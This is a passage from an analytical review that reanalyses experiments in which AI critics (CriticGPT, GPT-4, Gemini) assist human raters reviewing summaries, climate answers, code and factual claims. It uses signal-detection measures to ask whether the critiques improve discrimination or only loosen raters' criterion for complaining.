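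The gain was concentrated on the planted flaws. Complaints that the researchers call "valid and novel" rose only from 0.18 ± 0.05 to 0.24 ± 0.06 per summary. The paper does not define "novel", but the term probably refers to valid points other than the intended one. On that reading, complaints about anything other than the planted flaw rose from about 0.41 to 0.63 per summary. Only about a quarter of the extra complaints were valid, so precision fell from 44% to 38%. The numbers are too small to show that precision really fell, but there is no sign in them that labelers judged the rest of the summary any better with help.

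### What would happen with sound summaries?

Every summary in this check had a planted flaw, and any complaint that matched it automatically counted as valid. This raised precision, which would be lower in ordinary use, where many summaries have no serious flaw.

Suppose a sound summary draws as many false complaints as a misleading one did, on average 0.23 without AI help and 0.39 with it.

| Share of summaries with a flaw | Precision without help | Precision with help | Marginal precision |
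|---|---|---|---|
| All | 73% | 71% | 68% |
| Half | 57% | 55% | 51% |
| One in ten | 21% | 20% | 17% |

Precision barely changes with help in any row, but where flaws are rare, five in six of the extra complaints are false.

The same assumption allows a rough estimate of d'. Suppose that any complaint about a summary counts as flagging it, and that complaints fall on summaries at random. Labelers without help would then flag 57% of flawed summaries and 20% of sound ones, which gives a d' of about 1.0. Labelers with help would flag 74% and 32%, which gives a d' of about 1.1. Nearly all of the change would be in the criterion, which would go from fairly strict (c = 0.32) to slightly loose (c = −0.09).

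This estimate doesn't account for what the complaints are about, and labelers with help named the planted flaw much more often. That would benefit someone who reads the complaints and acts on them, but someone who records only whether the labeler complained might gain very little.

The summary writers' verdicts on which criticisms were valid are also uncertain. The writers knew the text and the flaw, so they were harder to mislead than most readers. But they came from the same pool of labelers that had trained the critic and may, like the critic, have favored more detail. Saunders and colleagues do not report whether the writers knew which criticisms came from assisted labelers. The researchers also acknowledge that some assisted criticisms were fairly unimportant.

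### Model-written and honest summaries

When labelers judged the model's own summaries, they criticized 54% of them without help and 78% with it, and the average rating fell from 5.6 to 4.9 out of 7. OpenAI's *AI-written critiques help humans notice flaws* (2022), a short account for general readers, reported that labelers with help found 50% more flaws in model-written summaries. But the researchers had counted criticisms of these summaries, and nobody had established which ones described real flaws, so labelers may only have become fussier.

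The ratings do not establish whether assistance made labelers more discerning or only harsher, because they reflect both what labelers noticed and how harshly they judged it. The ratings are also noisy. One labeler with assistance pointed out that the soldiers had not come for the girl's mother and graded the error critical, but still gave the summary 7 out of 7.

The honest summaries are the closest thing in the experiment to sound work, and labelers with help also complained more about these. OpenAI released the experiment's results, including the critiques shown, the complaints, the ratings and the intended criticisms. Someone could in principle compare how often labelers complained about honest and misleading summaries, and calculate d' with and without help. The 1-to-7 ratings would also allow a measure that, unlike d', does not assume equal variation.

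An honest summary may still be wrong, and a correct objection to it would then count as a false alarm. One honest summary of a story about two colleagues at a golf course said the narrator looked for his coworker at "the court". The labeler without help gave it 7 out of 7 and made no complaint, while the labeler with help used the critic's correction.

Mistakes of this kind would make any improvement look smaller. In the earlier example, the rater's d' rises from 1.03 to 1.53 with no extra false alarms. If 30% of the supposedly sound items had a flaw as easy to find as the planted ones, the rater's measured d' would rise only from 0.62 to 0.93. A rise in the reanalysis would therefore be good evidence of better discrimination, but finding no rise would be only weak evidence against it. To avoid this problem, someone would first have to check the honest summaries against the original texts.

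Even then, the reanalysis would be small, with 80 to 100 summaries of each kind in each condition. The change in d' would have a standard error of about 0.3, so a true rise of 0.5 would often go undetected. Using the ratings might reduce this error somewhat. The paper's description of the released data also does not mention the authors' verdicts on validity, so rechecking precision might require new judges.

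The examples printed in the paper are not representative of the full data. The researchers chose them from cases where every assisted labeler had used at least one critique, so every honest summary among them received a complaint from an assisted labeler.

### Raters with relevant degrees and a GPT-4 critic

In *Assessing Large Language Models on Climate Information*, Bulian, Schäfer and colleagues (2024), mostly from Google DeepMind and the University of Zurich, studied raters who knew more about their subject. The 32 raters had degrees in fields related to climate and had to pass an admission test. In autumn 2023, they judged AI answers, each a few sentences long, to questions about climate change. They scored each answer from 1 to 5 on eight qualities, such as style and accuracy. When they gave a 1 or a 2, they also had to choose the problem from a list.

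GPT-4 wrote one critique for each quality. For qualities that concern content, such as accuracy, it received Wikipedia passages and had to quote them to support its objections. Unlike the critic in the summary experiment, it could reply that it had no criticism.

To test whether the critiques revealed real issues, the researchers wrote 30 questions and answers by hand, each with one issue from the list. Three raters judged each example with critiques and three without.

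| Who detected the issue | Without critiques | With critiques |
|---|---|---|
| At least one of the three raters | 25 of 30 (83%) | 28 of 30 (93%) |
| A majority | 18 of 30 (60%) | 23 of 30 (77%) |
| All three | 10 of 30 (33%) | 13 of 30 (43%) |

These counts imply that individual raters detected the issue in 53 of 90 judgements (59%) without critiques and in 64 of 90 (71%) with them. The gain for majorities is a net difference of only five examples. Even if majorities with critiques had missed nothing that majorities without them found, a standard paired test would give a p-value of about 0.06.

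The researchers wrote the issues into the answers, and a rater counted as detecting an issue if they chose it from the list. That is an easier test than naming a planted flaw in a summary, because the rater does not have to say where the problem is. Raters also chose some issues very often. When raters with critiques judged ordinary GPT-4 answers, they ticked "degree of (un)certainty not given when it should be" in 77% of ratings and a lack of detail in 61%. A rater with those habits would be counted as detecting either issue in a constructed example without noticing anything special about it.

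The scoring was strict in one respect. All the raters marked down the accuracy of an answer that relied on anecdotal evidence, but they received no credit because they had ticked "incorrect" instead.

All 30 examples were flawed, and Bulian and colleagues do not report how often raters ticked issues that were not there. The experiment therefore probably shows a higher hit rate, but it provides no evidence about false alarms. The researchers acknowledge that a critic may convince raters of issues that do not exist.

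Their examples include some doubtful critiques. One answer explained how carbon dioxide affects the minerals in plants. GPT-4 objected that it did not acknowledge the uncertainty about possible benefits, such as more farmland once frozen ground thaws, though the question had not asked about benefits. The raters gave the answer an average of 1.6 for conveying uncertainty, but nobody knows what they would have given it without the critique.

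Raters did not accept every critique. They gave higher scores when they found a critique unhelpful, which Bulian and colleagues take as a sign that the raters thought critically about it. But the raters may still have rejected the wrong critiques.

### Did exposure to critiques teach raters anything?

Bulian and colleagues separately compared three groups of raters judging GPT-4's answers to their 300 climate questions. One group had never seen critiques, another had seen them only in earlier studies, on other answers, and the third had critiques of the answers they were judging. Raters who had seen critiques before reported more issues than those who never had, but fewer than those who had critiques at the time. The researchers suggest that raters learn from repeated exposure and then perform better on their own.

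The average scores do not all follow that pattern.

| Quality | Never saw critiques | Saw them earlier | Critiques present |
|---|---|---|---|
| Style | 4.45 | 4.59 | 4.35 |
| Clarity | 4.57 | 4.63 | 4.34 |
| Correct language | 4.74 | 4.66 | 4.38 |
| Neutral tone | 4.35 | 3.24 | 3.26 |
| Accuracy | 4.49 | 3.86 | 3.67 |
| Specificity | 4.41 | 3.43 | 3.13 |
| Completeness | 4.32 | 3.30 | 2.61 |
| Uncertainty | 3.38 | 2.78 | 2.21 |

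The raters with earlier exposure fell between the other groups on five of the eight qualities. They were the most generous group on style and clarity, and as severe on tone as the raters who had critiques.

Nobody knew which of these answers had real flaws, so lower scores may mean that raters noticed more flaws or that they had become stricter. The raters who had never seen critiques were also a separate group of people, who may have been more lenient from the start. Those who had seen critiques earlier had also practised the task, and practice alone could have changed their scores.

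Two details suggest that the raters' standards had changed, at least in part. First, raters who had seen critiques earlier gave scores for neutral tone that were more than a full point lower, and whether a short answer is biased depends largely on what the rater counts as bias. Second, in one of the paper's examples, an answer said correctly that volcanoes emit less carbon dioxide than people do, and added that human emissions are the main driver of climate change. Raters gave it 2.0 for tone and ticked bias and persuasion as issues. The researchers explain that the question had not asked about the causes of climate change. Raters can learn to apply such a rule consistently, but doing so reflects a new standard for bias more than a better ability to detect it.

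The lower scores for correct language are harder to explain as better detection. Scores were 4.38 when critiques were present and 4.66 among raters who had only seen them earlier, but raters with critiques ticked a specific language problem in fewer than one in 200 ratings of GPT-4's answers. They had to name a problem only if they gave a 1 or a 2, so some may have noticed small mistakes without reporting them. A list of criticisms is at least as likely to have made them reluctant to give full marks.

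A real gain in skill is more plausible for accuracy. Someone who has read many critiques that quote Wikipedia may know more about climate science, or may have learned which claims to check. The researchers could test this by giving both groups the 30 constructed examples without critiques, mixed with 30 sound answers. Including the sound answers would show whether the groups differ in false alarms.

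## What did the experiments on code find?

In 2024, McAleese and colleagues tested critique assistance on code, using CriticGPT, a critic from the GPT-4 family. The summary experiment had only compared people who had help with people who didn't. McAleese and colleagues also measured how well the critic did alone, so they could estimate what a person adds.

### How the CriticGPT experiment worked

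CriticGPT receives a question and an answer and writes comments, each attached to a quoted passage of the answer. In one example, the task was to write a function that opens files only if they are inside a directory called "/safedir". ChatGPT's function checked whether the file's path began with that name. One of CriticGPT's comments identified a real security hole, which was that someone could get past the check with a similarly named directory. Another criticized the function for opening files only for reading, although the task required nothing else. A good reviewer would keep the first comment and delete the second.

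The researchers used two kinds of flawed answers. For the first, contractors planted bugs in ChatGPT's code with a critic at hand, and were supposed to check that the critic missed each bug in at least one of three attempts. The researchers did not strictly enforce this rule, but it made the bugs noticeably subtler. The other answers contained "detected" bugs, which ChatGPT had made itself. These are more natural, but an earlier rater had already caught each one.

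Contractors preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human ones more than 80% of the time on planted bugs and 63% of the time on detected bugs. Part of the difference may come from training, since most of the critic's training examples contained planted bugs. McAleese and colleagues found that, before they added a search procedure, the critic had learned to leave out many types of error that contractors rarely planted. They report the results for teams on detected bugs, where the critic's advantage was smaller.

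In the team condition, contractors opened a review form that already contained the critic's comments. They could keep, edit or delete these comments and add their own. They often kept or deleted comments, and less often edited them or added new ones. A contractor who did nothing would have submitted the critic's review unchanged, whereas labelers in the summary experiment had to press a button to adopt a critique. The frequent deletions therefore suggest that contractors were checking the comments. They may have added few comments because they had stopped looking for bugs, or because the critic had left them little to add.

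Other contractors from the same pool then compared four reviews of the same code without knowing who or what had written them. They saw a description of the known bug and answered six questions on a scale from 1 to 7:

- whether the review pointed out that bug;
- whether it missed any clear and severe problem;
- whether it contained at least one nitpick;
- whether it contained at least one "fake problem", meaning a false complaint;
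- how concise it was;
- how good it was compared with the others.

### Teams compared with people working alone

People working with an AI critic wrote substantially more comprehensive reviews than people working alone, meaning that they missed fewer clear and severe problems. They also made more false complaints and nitpicks. Being readier to complain would produce both changes, but so would being better at telling flawed code from sound code and somewhat readier to complain.

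To tell these apart, McAleese and colleagues would have needed a group of unaided contractors who were asked to write longer reviews than usual, with about four comments per answer, the average for CriticGPT. They did not include one. If those contractors had matched the teams on both comprehensiveness and false complaints, the critic would have added nothing beyond what a request for longer reviews could achieve. If they had missed more bugs or made more false complaints, the critic's information would have been useful in itself.

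The overall ratings do not settle the question either. Contractors preferred the team's review to the unaided person's in 60.4% of comparisons. The researchers give a 69% confidence interval of 58.0% to 62.8%, or roughly 56% to 65% at the conventional 95% level. OpenAI's *Finding GPT‑4’s mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024), a summary for general readers, describes this as people with help outperforming people without it 60% of the time. But the figure measures which review a second person preferred, and that person may prefer a longer review even if its extra complaints are no more reliable.

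### Teams compared with the critic working alone

Teams were about as comprehensive as CriticGPT but made fewer false complaints and nitpicks, which is good evidence that people filtered the critic's comments with some skill. If a critique had four comments and a 70% chance that one of them named the bug, deleting a comment at random would reduce that chance to about 53%. Contractors often deleted comments, yet their reviews remained about as comprehensive as the critic's, so they must either have deleted mostly the right comments or made up for the loss with their own. The first is more likely because they added comments less often than they deleted them.

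Pairing people with CriticGPT also worked better than dividing the answers between them would. If people reviewed half the answers and CriticGPT reviewed the other half, the reviews would on average be less comprehensive than CriticGPT's. The teams avoided that loss and still made fewer false complaints than CriticGPT alone.

Raters' overall scores did not clearly reflect this improvement. Raters preferred CriticGPT's own reviews to human ones in 62.8% of comparisons, slightly more often than they preferred the teams' reviews to human ones, but the difference is well within the margin of error.

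### Moving the critic along a trade-off curve

Longer critiques catch more bugs but also contain more nitpicks and false complaints, so McAleese and colleagues built a search procedure that lets them adjust this balance without retraining the model.

The procedure makes the critic start quoting a passage from the answer, so that it has to comment on something. It samples four ways of continuing, and a reward model trained on contractors' ratings scores them. The procedure keeps the best two, makes the critic quote another passage after each, and samples four continuations of both. After four rounds there are 28 candidate critiques, from which it selects the one with the highest value of

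reward model's score + length bonus × number of comments

Suppose the reward model gives 1.2 to a critique with three comments and 0.9 to a version with a fourth, doubtful one. With a length bonus of 0.2 per comment, the totals are 1.8 and 1.7, so the procedure chooses the shorter critique. With a bonus of 0.4, they are 2.4 and 2.5, so it chooses the longer one. The procedure favors an extra comment only if it lowers the reward model's score by less than the bonus. The bonus therefore works much like a criterion, and a larger bonus lets weaker complaints through.

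The researchers tried four values of the bonus, which produced critiques averaging two, three, four and five comments. They plotted how comprehensive the critiques were against how well they avoided nitpicks and false complaints. The points form a curve along which one quality improves as the other worsens.

At every setting of the length bonus, the critic alone was either less comprehensive than the teams or made more spurious complaints. A change in how readily the critic complains therefore cannot explain the teams' advantage. The people must have contributed information about which comments were right.

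But this curve describes the critic, and McAleese and colleagues did not draw one for people. Unaided contractors appear as a single point, with less comprehensive reviews and fewer spurious complaints. Asking them to write shorter and longer reviews would have produced a human curve. People working alone could match any team on that curve by complaining more, so only teams that also lay beyond it would show that the person and critic together were better at telling flawed code from sound code.

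Nobody knows which point on the critic's curve is best for training. McAleese and colleagues explain that the ideal test would be to collect a separate set of human ratings at each point, train a model on each set and compare the models, but that this would be too expensive.

### How reliable the comparison is

The detected-bug comparison contained no sound code, so it could not test whether teams would approve sound answers. A reviewer who assumed that every answer had a serious bug would always have been right. In *Evaluating Large Language Models for Code Review* (2025), models reviewing without people gave incorrect suggestions for up to 24.8% of correct code blocks, but the test did not measure how many of those suggestions a human reviewer would have deleted.

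The way contractors counted spurious complaints also favors short reviews. If each complaint has a 15% chance of being spurious, a review with two complaints has a 28% chance of containing at least one spurious complaint, and a review with four has a 48% chance.

The researchers combined nitpicks and false complaints into one measure on the trade-off curve, so a reviewer could improve on it by deleting only nitpicks, without getting better at recognizing false complaints. OpenAI reports in its summary that the teams also made fewer false complaints than the critic, which suggests that they did more than delete nitpicks. But OpenAI acknowledges that trainers sometimes make labeling mistakes after seeing the critic's false complaints.

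Contractors agreed more about whether a review had named the known bug than about whether it was comprehensive or contained a nitpick or a false complaint. If their disagreements were random, the difference between teams and the critic would look smaller than it was. It would be more serious if raters missed the same errors as the teams. If contractors on a team delete false complaints that look wrong to them but keep the plausible ones, raters with the same background will overlook those that remain and overestimate the team's accuracy. To measure this, the researchers could have asked people who knew the relevant libraries better to check a sample of the complaints that teams kept.

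### The answers that raters had called flawless

McAleese and colleagues also looked for errors in ChatGPT's training data by running CriticGPT, without the search procedure, on a large set of answers that a contractor had rated "flawless". Most of the tasks did not involve code. Where the critic reported a problem, contractors reviewed the answer again with the critique beside it. In 24% of these cases, they said the critique had found a problem that substantially lowered their rating. In a separate replication without critiques, a second contractor gave "flawless" answers similarly low ratings only 6% of the time.

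The fourfold difference may overstate how much critiques help people notice serious problems, because the 24% comes only from answers the critic had objected to, while the 6% comes from "flawless" answers in general. If the critic is any good, the answers it objects to will contain more real flaws, and a second contractor would downgrade more of them even without seeing a critique.

Suppose that 100 out of 1,000 "flawless" answers have a serious flaw. A second contractor working alone finds 60 of them and never downgrades a sound answer, which gives the observed rate of 6%. Now suppose that the critic objects to 80 of the flawed answers and 180 of the sound ones. If the same contractor reviewed these 260 answers without seeing the critiques, they would still find 60% of the flaws, so they would downgrade 48 answers, or 18%, which is triple the original rate purely because of how the answers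 were selected.

To reach 24%, contractors with critiques would have to downgrade about 14 more answers. These could be flawed answers they would otherwise have missed, which would mean the critiques improved their judgement, or sound answers the critic misled them about, which would mean the critiques made it worse. The published percentages would be the same either way.

The critic's selection probably had some effect. McAleese and colleagues were more likely to catch a problem, and got fewer false complaints, when they prioritized tasks whose critiques the reward model scored highly. The size of the effect is unknown, so the critiques may still account for most of the rise.

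The researchers could have separated the two by withholding the critique from a random half of the answers the critic objected to. An independent expert would then have had to check which of the downgraded answers were really flawed. The existing result does suggest that contractors did not accept everything they read, because in 76% of cases they reported no problem serious enough to lower the rating substantially. Some of those critiques may have described only minor problems, though.

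### Professional developers with a review by GPT-4

Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, ran a controlled experiment with 29 developers who had a median of ten years' programming experience. The developers reviewed small Java or Python programs, such as a maze generator and a to-do list. The researchers had planted 48 flaws in 12 versions of the programs. Most, such as duplicated code or misleading documentation, would make the code harder to maintain, but about a quarter to a third were functional errors. In a number converter, for example, the hexadecimal option used base 8 instead of 16.

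The researchers asked each developer to review three different programs, each under a different condition, and 18 of the 29 completed all three. In the first condition, developers had no assistance. In the second, they started from a review that GPT-4 had written from a simple prompt. For the third, the researchers wrote a review naming every planted flaw, had ChatGPT rephrase it and told the developers it was automatic. Each condition had 24 reviews, spread over the same programs. The row below for developers' own issues is calculated from the averages.

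| For each review, unless stated otherwise | No assistance | GPT-4's review | Complete review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Issues reported, average | 7.7 | 11.8 | 9.6 |
| Issues kept from the supplied review, average | – | 7.1 | 4.0 |
| Developer's own issues, average | 7.7 | 4.7 | 5.6 |
| Planted flaws found, median | 50% | 50% | usually 100% |
| Different lines commented on, all reviews together | 484 | 371 | 407 |
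| Minutes, average (median) | 42 (37) | 56 (42) | 57 (50) |

With GPT-4's help, developers reported about four more issues per review but did not find more of the planted flaws. Two outside developers judged severity on a scale from 1 (need not delay approval) to 3 (a showstopper). The planted flaws averaged 2.2, other issues that developers found without assistance averaged 1.8, and GPT-4's other issues averaged 1.6. Tufano and colleagues conclude that GPT-4's reviews helped developers find more low-severity issues but no more high-severity ones. However, the two judges agreed only modestly, and they rated many of the planted flaws as moderate.

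The experiment was also too small to rule out a substantial effect. In the researchers' statistical model, GPT-4's review left the odds of finding a planted flaw practically unchanged, but the 95% confidence interval runs from half to twice the odds without it. For a developer who finds 50% of the flaws alone, that interval corresponds to finding between 33% and 66% with the review.

The lack of improvement is still surprising, because GPT-4's reviews named an average of 42% of the planted flaws. Developers kept 89% of GPT-4's issues on average. If they had kept its correct findings at that rate and searched as well as before, the model of assistance described earlier would predict a hit rate of

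1 − (1 − 0.50) × (1 − 0.42 × 0.89) ≈ 69%

One possible explanation is that developers searched less. Those given GPT-4's review mostly commented on places it had already mentioned. On the Java number converter, three developers without assistance found eight issues in places that neither of the others had mentioned, while three with GPT-4's review found only three such issues. If a team relies on several reviewers to notice different things, it would lose some of that benefit by giving them all the same critique.

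The other explanation is that GPT-4 named the flaws that developers would have found anyway. If the 89% applies to the planted flaws, about 37 of the 50 percentage points in the hit rate came from GPT-4's review. The other 13 points came from flaws GPT-4 missed, and developers found about 22% of those. Those flaws may have been harder to find. If unaided developers found every flaw that GPT-4 named, they found only 14% of the rest, so assistance didn't lower success on the flaws GPT-4 missed. If they found half of each group, assistance cut success on the missed flaws by more than half. Tufano and colleagues have released their data, so someone could compare the results flaw by flaw.

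The experiment does not measure false complaints. The researchers say that developers considered the kept issues valid, but nobody independently checked whether they were, and the severity scale had no option for a problem that did not exist. Every program had at least one planted flaw, so the experiment also cannot give a false-alarm rate for sound code.

Assistance did not save developers time. Those with GPT-4's review took 14 minutes longer on average and five minutes longer at the median, though the differences were not statistically significant. Even when the supplied review was completely correct, developers had to read it and check it against the code. They were about equally confident in their reviews in all three conditions.

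These findings are less favorable to critique assistance than those of McAleese and colleagues, and differences between the experiments may explain why. CriticGPT was trained specifically to find bugs, whereas Tufano and colleagues used ordinary ChatGPT. The developers in their experiment also wrote fairly long reviews when working alone, so they had less to gain from a tool that encourages people to write more. Finally, raters in the OpenAI experiment judged how "comprehensive" a review was about severe problems, while Tufano and colleagues counted specific flaws, many of which did not affect what the program did.

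Tufano and colleagues recommend showing developers the automatic review only after they have finished their own. That would keep the automatic review from influencing their own search, but developers may not like working this way. *Rethinking Code Review Workflows with LLM Assistance* (2025) describes a field experiment at the Swedish company WirelessCar, where developers generally preferred a tool that gave them the AI's review at the start to one they could consult on demand. Their preference depended on how well they knew the code and how serious the change was.

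### What later studies add

*(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) tests how well AI agents find bugs, but its controlled evidence about human reviewers still comes from the experiment by Tufano and colleagues. Other recent studies measure whether people agree with AI reviews or act on them, which is easier to observe than whether people find more flaws.

Gao, Muñoz Barón and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Impact of Explainable AI on Trust in AI-Assisted Code Review*, asked 34 participants to accept or reject real changes to a Python project. Participants saw the AI's recommendation alone, with its review comments, or with both the comments and explanations attached to particular lines of code. They agreed with the AI most often, 89% of the time, when they saw the comments without the explanations, and least often when they saw only the recommendation. They trusted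 the AI most when they saw everything. Gao and colleagues suggest that fuller explanations may prompt developers to question the AI more. That would be an improvement only if developers question it more when it is wrong, which agreement rates alone cannot show. The experiment also had no group without AI advice, so it cannot show whether the advice helped.

In everyday work, developers act on far fewer AI comments than the 89% that participants kept in the controlled experiment. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (2026) found that developers adopted 16.6% of code suggestions from AI agents and 56.5% of those from human reviewers. *Does AI Code Review Lead to Code Changes?* (2025) found that 60% of valid human comments led to code changes, compared with 0.9% to 19.2% of valid AI comments, depending on the tool.

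These lower rates do not prove that developers are good at rejecting false complaints. Participants in the experiment could accept a comment effortlessly by leaving it in the review, while developers at work had to change the code. Developers may ignore a correct comment because the problem is too small to be worth fixing. The low rate for comments that the 2025 study counted as valid suggests that this happens often. Developers may also trust a tool too much even if they ignore many of its comments. In *Automated Code Review In Practice* (2024), a study of industrial use, developers did not act on 26% of a tool's comments, but one respondent worried that reviewers would assume the bot had already reported every problem.

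The best evidence on review time comes from a randomized trial that Meta ran in October and November 2024. Meta tested AI-written patches (proposed fixes for problems a human reviewer has raised) rather than critiques. *AI-Assisted Fixes to Code Review Comments at Scale* (2025) reports that reviewers who saw the patches spent 5.5% longer looking at each change, apparently because they felt responsible for checking the patches. The slowdown disappeared when Meta collapsed the patches for reviewers and showed them only to the code's authors. Critiques could slow reviewers in a similar way, since a reviewer who takes them seriously also has to check them.

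AI critics have changed since the experiments with GPT-4. *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (2026) tested Claude 5.5 models, reviewing alone, on patches that looked plausible but were wrong. When these models rejected a patch, they gave an average of 1.3 reasons, and 89% of those reasons were claims that the code would not work properly. GPT-4's reviews in the experiment by Tufano and colleagues listed an average of 8.8 issues, many of them minor. The tasks were different, but a critic that makes a few serious claims gives a human reviewer fewer minor complaints to sort through.

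The newer models also had trouble deciding whether a suspected problem justified rejecting a patch. In 163 reviews they described a specific functional concern but passed the patch anyway, compared with 106 in which they passed it without raising any concern. A person who read those comments might have rejected some of the patches, so judging a critic only by its final verdict can understate how useful it would be as an assistant. When the models wrongly rejected a patch, they mostly objected to behavior that was also in the project's official fix. A human reviewer would find such a complaint hard to dismiss from the code alone, because the code does behave as the critic describes. The reviewer would also need to know that the project's developers accept that behavior.

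## Do critiques help raters reach the right verdict?

Developers who train a model on human feedback often use only the rater's verdict, such as which of two answers is better or whether an answer is correct. A rater can list more flaws and still reach the same verdict. Researchers have therefore tested verdicts directly in several experiments, using work for which they already knew the correct verdict.

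### Why a forced choice largely removes the criterion

In a forced choice, the rater sees one flawed item and one sound item and must pick the sound one. A rater who becomes readier to complain will object to both items more often, which doesn't help in choosing between them.

In the standard model, the rater rejects whichever item gives more evidence of a flaw. The evidence from the two items differs by d' on average. Each item's evidence has a standard deviation of 1, so the difference between them has a standard deviation of √2. The rater chooses correctly whenever the flawed item happens to give more evidence, which leads to

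d' = √2 × z(proportion correct)

The rater from the first example, with a d' of 1.03, would choose correctly in about 77% of pairs. A pure change of criterion would leave that figure unchanged, but a rise in d' to 1.53 would increase it to 86%. An experimenter would need about 270 pairs in each condition to detect that increase. Judging each item separately would require about as many items, 280 flawed and 280 sound, but twice as many verdicts.

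Raters can still be biased in a forced choice. Some may favor the item they read first, but randomizing the order cancels this out. Critiquing only one item causes more trouble, because the rater may lean towards the other. Suppose this lean is worth half a standard deviation of evidence. The rater with a d' of 1.03 would then choose correctly in 86% of pairs when the critique is about the flawed item, but in only 65% when it is about the sound one. If the critic picks its target at random, the average is 75%, slightly worse than without help. If it picks the flawed item in 70% of pairs, the average is 80%, even if the rater checks none of the criticisms.

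Critiques of both items reduce this problem, although a longer or more alarming list on one side could have the same effect.

### Two early tests with pairs

Besides their main experiment on summaries, Saunders and colleagues tested critiques in comparison tasks. They checked each rater's choice against the judgement of a panel of five unaided people. Critiques written by people significantly improved agreement with the panel, but the gains from model-written critiques were not statistically significant.

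A panel is more reliable than one person, but its members may all miss the same flaw. If a critique helps a rater notice that flaw, the rater would be marked wrong for disagreeing with the panel. The test could therefore understate the benefit of critiques where raters need them most. Even so, the result for human-written critiques suggests that raters can use good critiques to make better choices, and that the 2022 models did not write good enough ones.

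McAleese and colleagues used a more objective standard, whether a program passes its tests. They had ChatGPT attempt difficult competition-style programming problems repeatedly, until they had one program for each problem that passed the tests and one that failed. Contractors had 20 minutes to say which of the two was correct and could not run the code. Some worked alone, and others also saw a critique of each program from an early GPT-4-sized critic.

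The researchers' chart of accuracy at each level of difficulty shows that critiques had a small effect, which could be due to chance. The contractors' accuracy fell steeply as the problems got harder, so a better critic would have had plenty of room to help.

McAleese and colleagues suspect that the critic used too little compute. They needed many attempts to find a passing program, but the critic had only one attempt at each critique and could not spot the bugs. The critic and the programmer were also similar models. If ChatGPT usually writes the failing program, a critic from the same family may well treat that program as normal and the passing one as suspicious.

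The test may also have been too small to detect a modest gain. Detecting a rise from 65% to 70% correct, for example, requires about 1,400 pairs in each condition, and McAleese and colleagues do not report how many they had.

The best-supported explanation for this result is that the critic was weak, since the researchers saw that it missed the bugs. In the main experiment, by contrast, critics caught most of the planted bugs. The result is also consistent with critiques only making raters readier to complain, but the test provides little evidence for that explanation, because a critique that doesn't mention the bug gives the rater nothing useful to check. A fairer test would give the critic as many attempts as the model that wrote the programs.

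### Checking facts with different kinds of help

Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) tested single verdicts with known answers in *Human-AI Complementarity*. They collected 1,918 sentences from responses by Google's chatbot Gemini. Three trained fact-checkers labeled each sentence accurate or inaccurate, and the majority label counted as the truth. People recruited online then judged the same sentences.

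The assistant was a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro that the researchers had trained to check facts. It split a sentence into separate claims, searched the web, selected quotes as evidence, explained its reasoning and gave a verdict. The researchers ran it 50 times on each sentence, took the most common verdict, and measured confidence by the share of runs that gave it. Unlike most of the critics described so far, this one could also argue that the work was sound.

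The AI alone judged 87.7% of the sentences correctly, and people working alone judged 75.1% correctly. The researchers then focused on 280 sentences where the AI's confidence was 62% or lower. The AI was correct on only 60.5% of these, so a rater who always copied it would do worse than one who ignored it. Nine groups saw different parts of the AI's work, and a tenth worked without it. The groups averaged 72 people.

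Only one form of help significantly improved accuracy on these sentences. Raters who saw the search results and the selected quotes, without any reasoning or verdict, were right 73.3% of the time, compared with 67.3% for raters without help.

Jain and colleagues also report accuracy separately for cases where the AI's verdict was right and cases where it was wrong, so the verdict can be treated as the item under review. Disagreeing with a wrong verdict then counts as a hit, and disagreeing with a right one counts as a false alarm. The 45% and the last three columns of the table are calculated from the published accuracies.

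| What raters saw | Accuracy | Hits | False alarms | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing from the AI | 67.3% | 61.5% | 28.7% | 0.85 | 0.13 |
| Search results and quotes | 73.3% | 64.0% | 20.7% | 1.18 | 0.23 |
| The same, plus reasoning and verdicts | 69.8% | 45% | 14% | 0.95 | 0.60 |

Raters in the first row never saw the AI's verdict, so their figures show how often they happened to disagree with it.

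Raters who saw the reasoning and verdicts disagreed with the AI much less often, whether it was right or wrong. Most of this change came from a stricter criterion for disagreeing, and their ability to tell the AI's right verdicts from its wrong ones (d') barely rose. Showing raters only the quotes improved their discrimination, because they disagreed with fewer of the AI's right verdicts and at least as many of its wrong ones.

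Raters relied too much on the AI even when they saw its confidence score. When the AI was wrong, raters who saw only its verdict and that score did significantly worse than unaided raters, although the AI's confidence in these verdicts never exceeded 62%.

Another group saw a simple debate, with one full argument that the sentence was accurate and another that it was inaccurate. These raters were right 64.9% of the time, which was not significantly different from working alone. The debate neither misled them when the AI was wrong nor helped them when it was right. Jain and colleagues suggest that raters may have ignored the arguments, which were twice as long as any other form of help. The model also had not been trained to argue both sides.

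### How firm is the result for quotes?

The benefit of showing quotes is uncertain. The result came from one of nine comparisons with unaided raters, and its p-value of 0.023 would not be significant after a standard correction for nine tests. In separate groups that could earn a bonus for accuracy, raters with quotes scored 72.4% and unaided raters scored 68.9%, but the difference was not significant.

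Experience also seems to matter, and a critic that helps beginners may make more skilled raters less accurate. When the researchers later returned to the same pool of people, who had more practice by then, unaided raters correctly judged 74.1% of the low-confidence sentences. Showing raters quotes no longer improved accuracy, and showing them the full output, including verdicts and confidence, reduced it to 70.0%.

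Raters took longer with every form of help, so some of the gain from quotes may have come from the extra time they spent on each sentence. However, raters who saw only the search results took the longest and showed no significant gain.

Jain and colleagues do not divide the results by whether the sentence itself was accurate, so readers can't tell from the published figures whether raters with quotes caught more inaccurate sentences or objected to fewer accurate ones. The second could happen without any gain in sensitivity.

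Suppose a third of the 280 sentences were inaccurate, and unaided raters flagged 70% of those and 34% of the accurate ones. Their accuracy would be 67% and their d' 0.94. If the same raters became more reluctant to flag sentences, they might flag 46% of the inaccurate ones and 15% of the accurate ones. Their d' would still be 0.94, but their accuracy would rise to 72%, an increase equal to most of the gain that Jain and colleagues observed.

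A more favorable explanation would produce much the same results. Raters could label a sentence "unsupported", which the researchers counted as calling it inaccurate. A rater who searches badly may find no support for a true sentence and label it unsupported, and a relevant quote would correct that mistake. The researchers have the true label for every sentence, so they could distinguish the two explanations by publishing hit and false-alarm rates for each group.

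### Can people and a model beat the model alone?

In an influential experiment, Bowman and colleagues (2022) found that people who could talk to a language model answered difficult questions better than either people or the model alone. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) reanalysed the data and suggested that people answered the questions they knew and otherwise trusted the model. That would be a simpler explanation than people being able to tell when the model was wrong.

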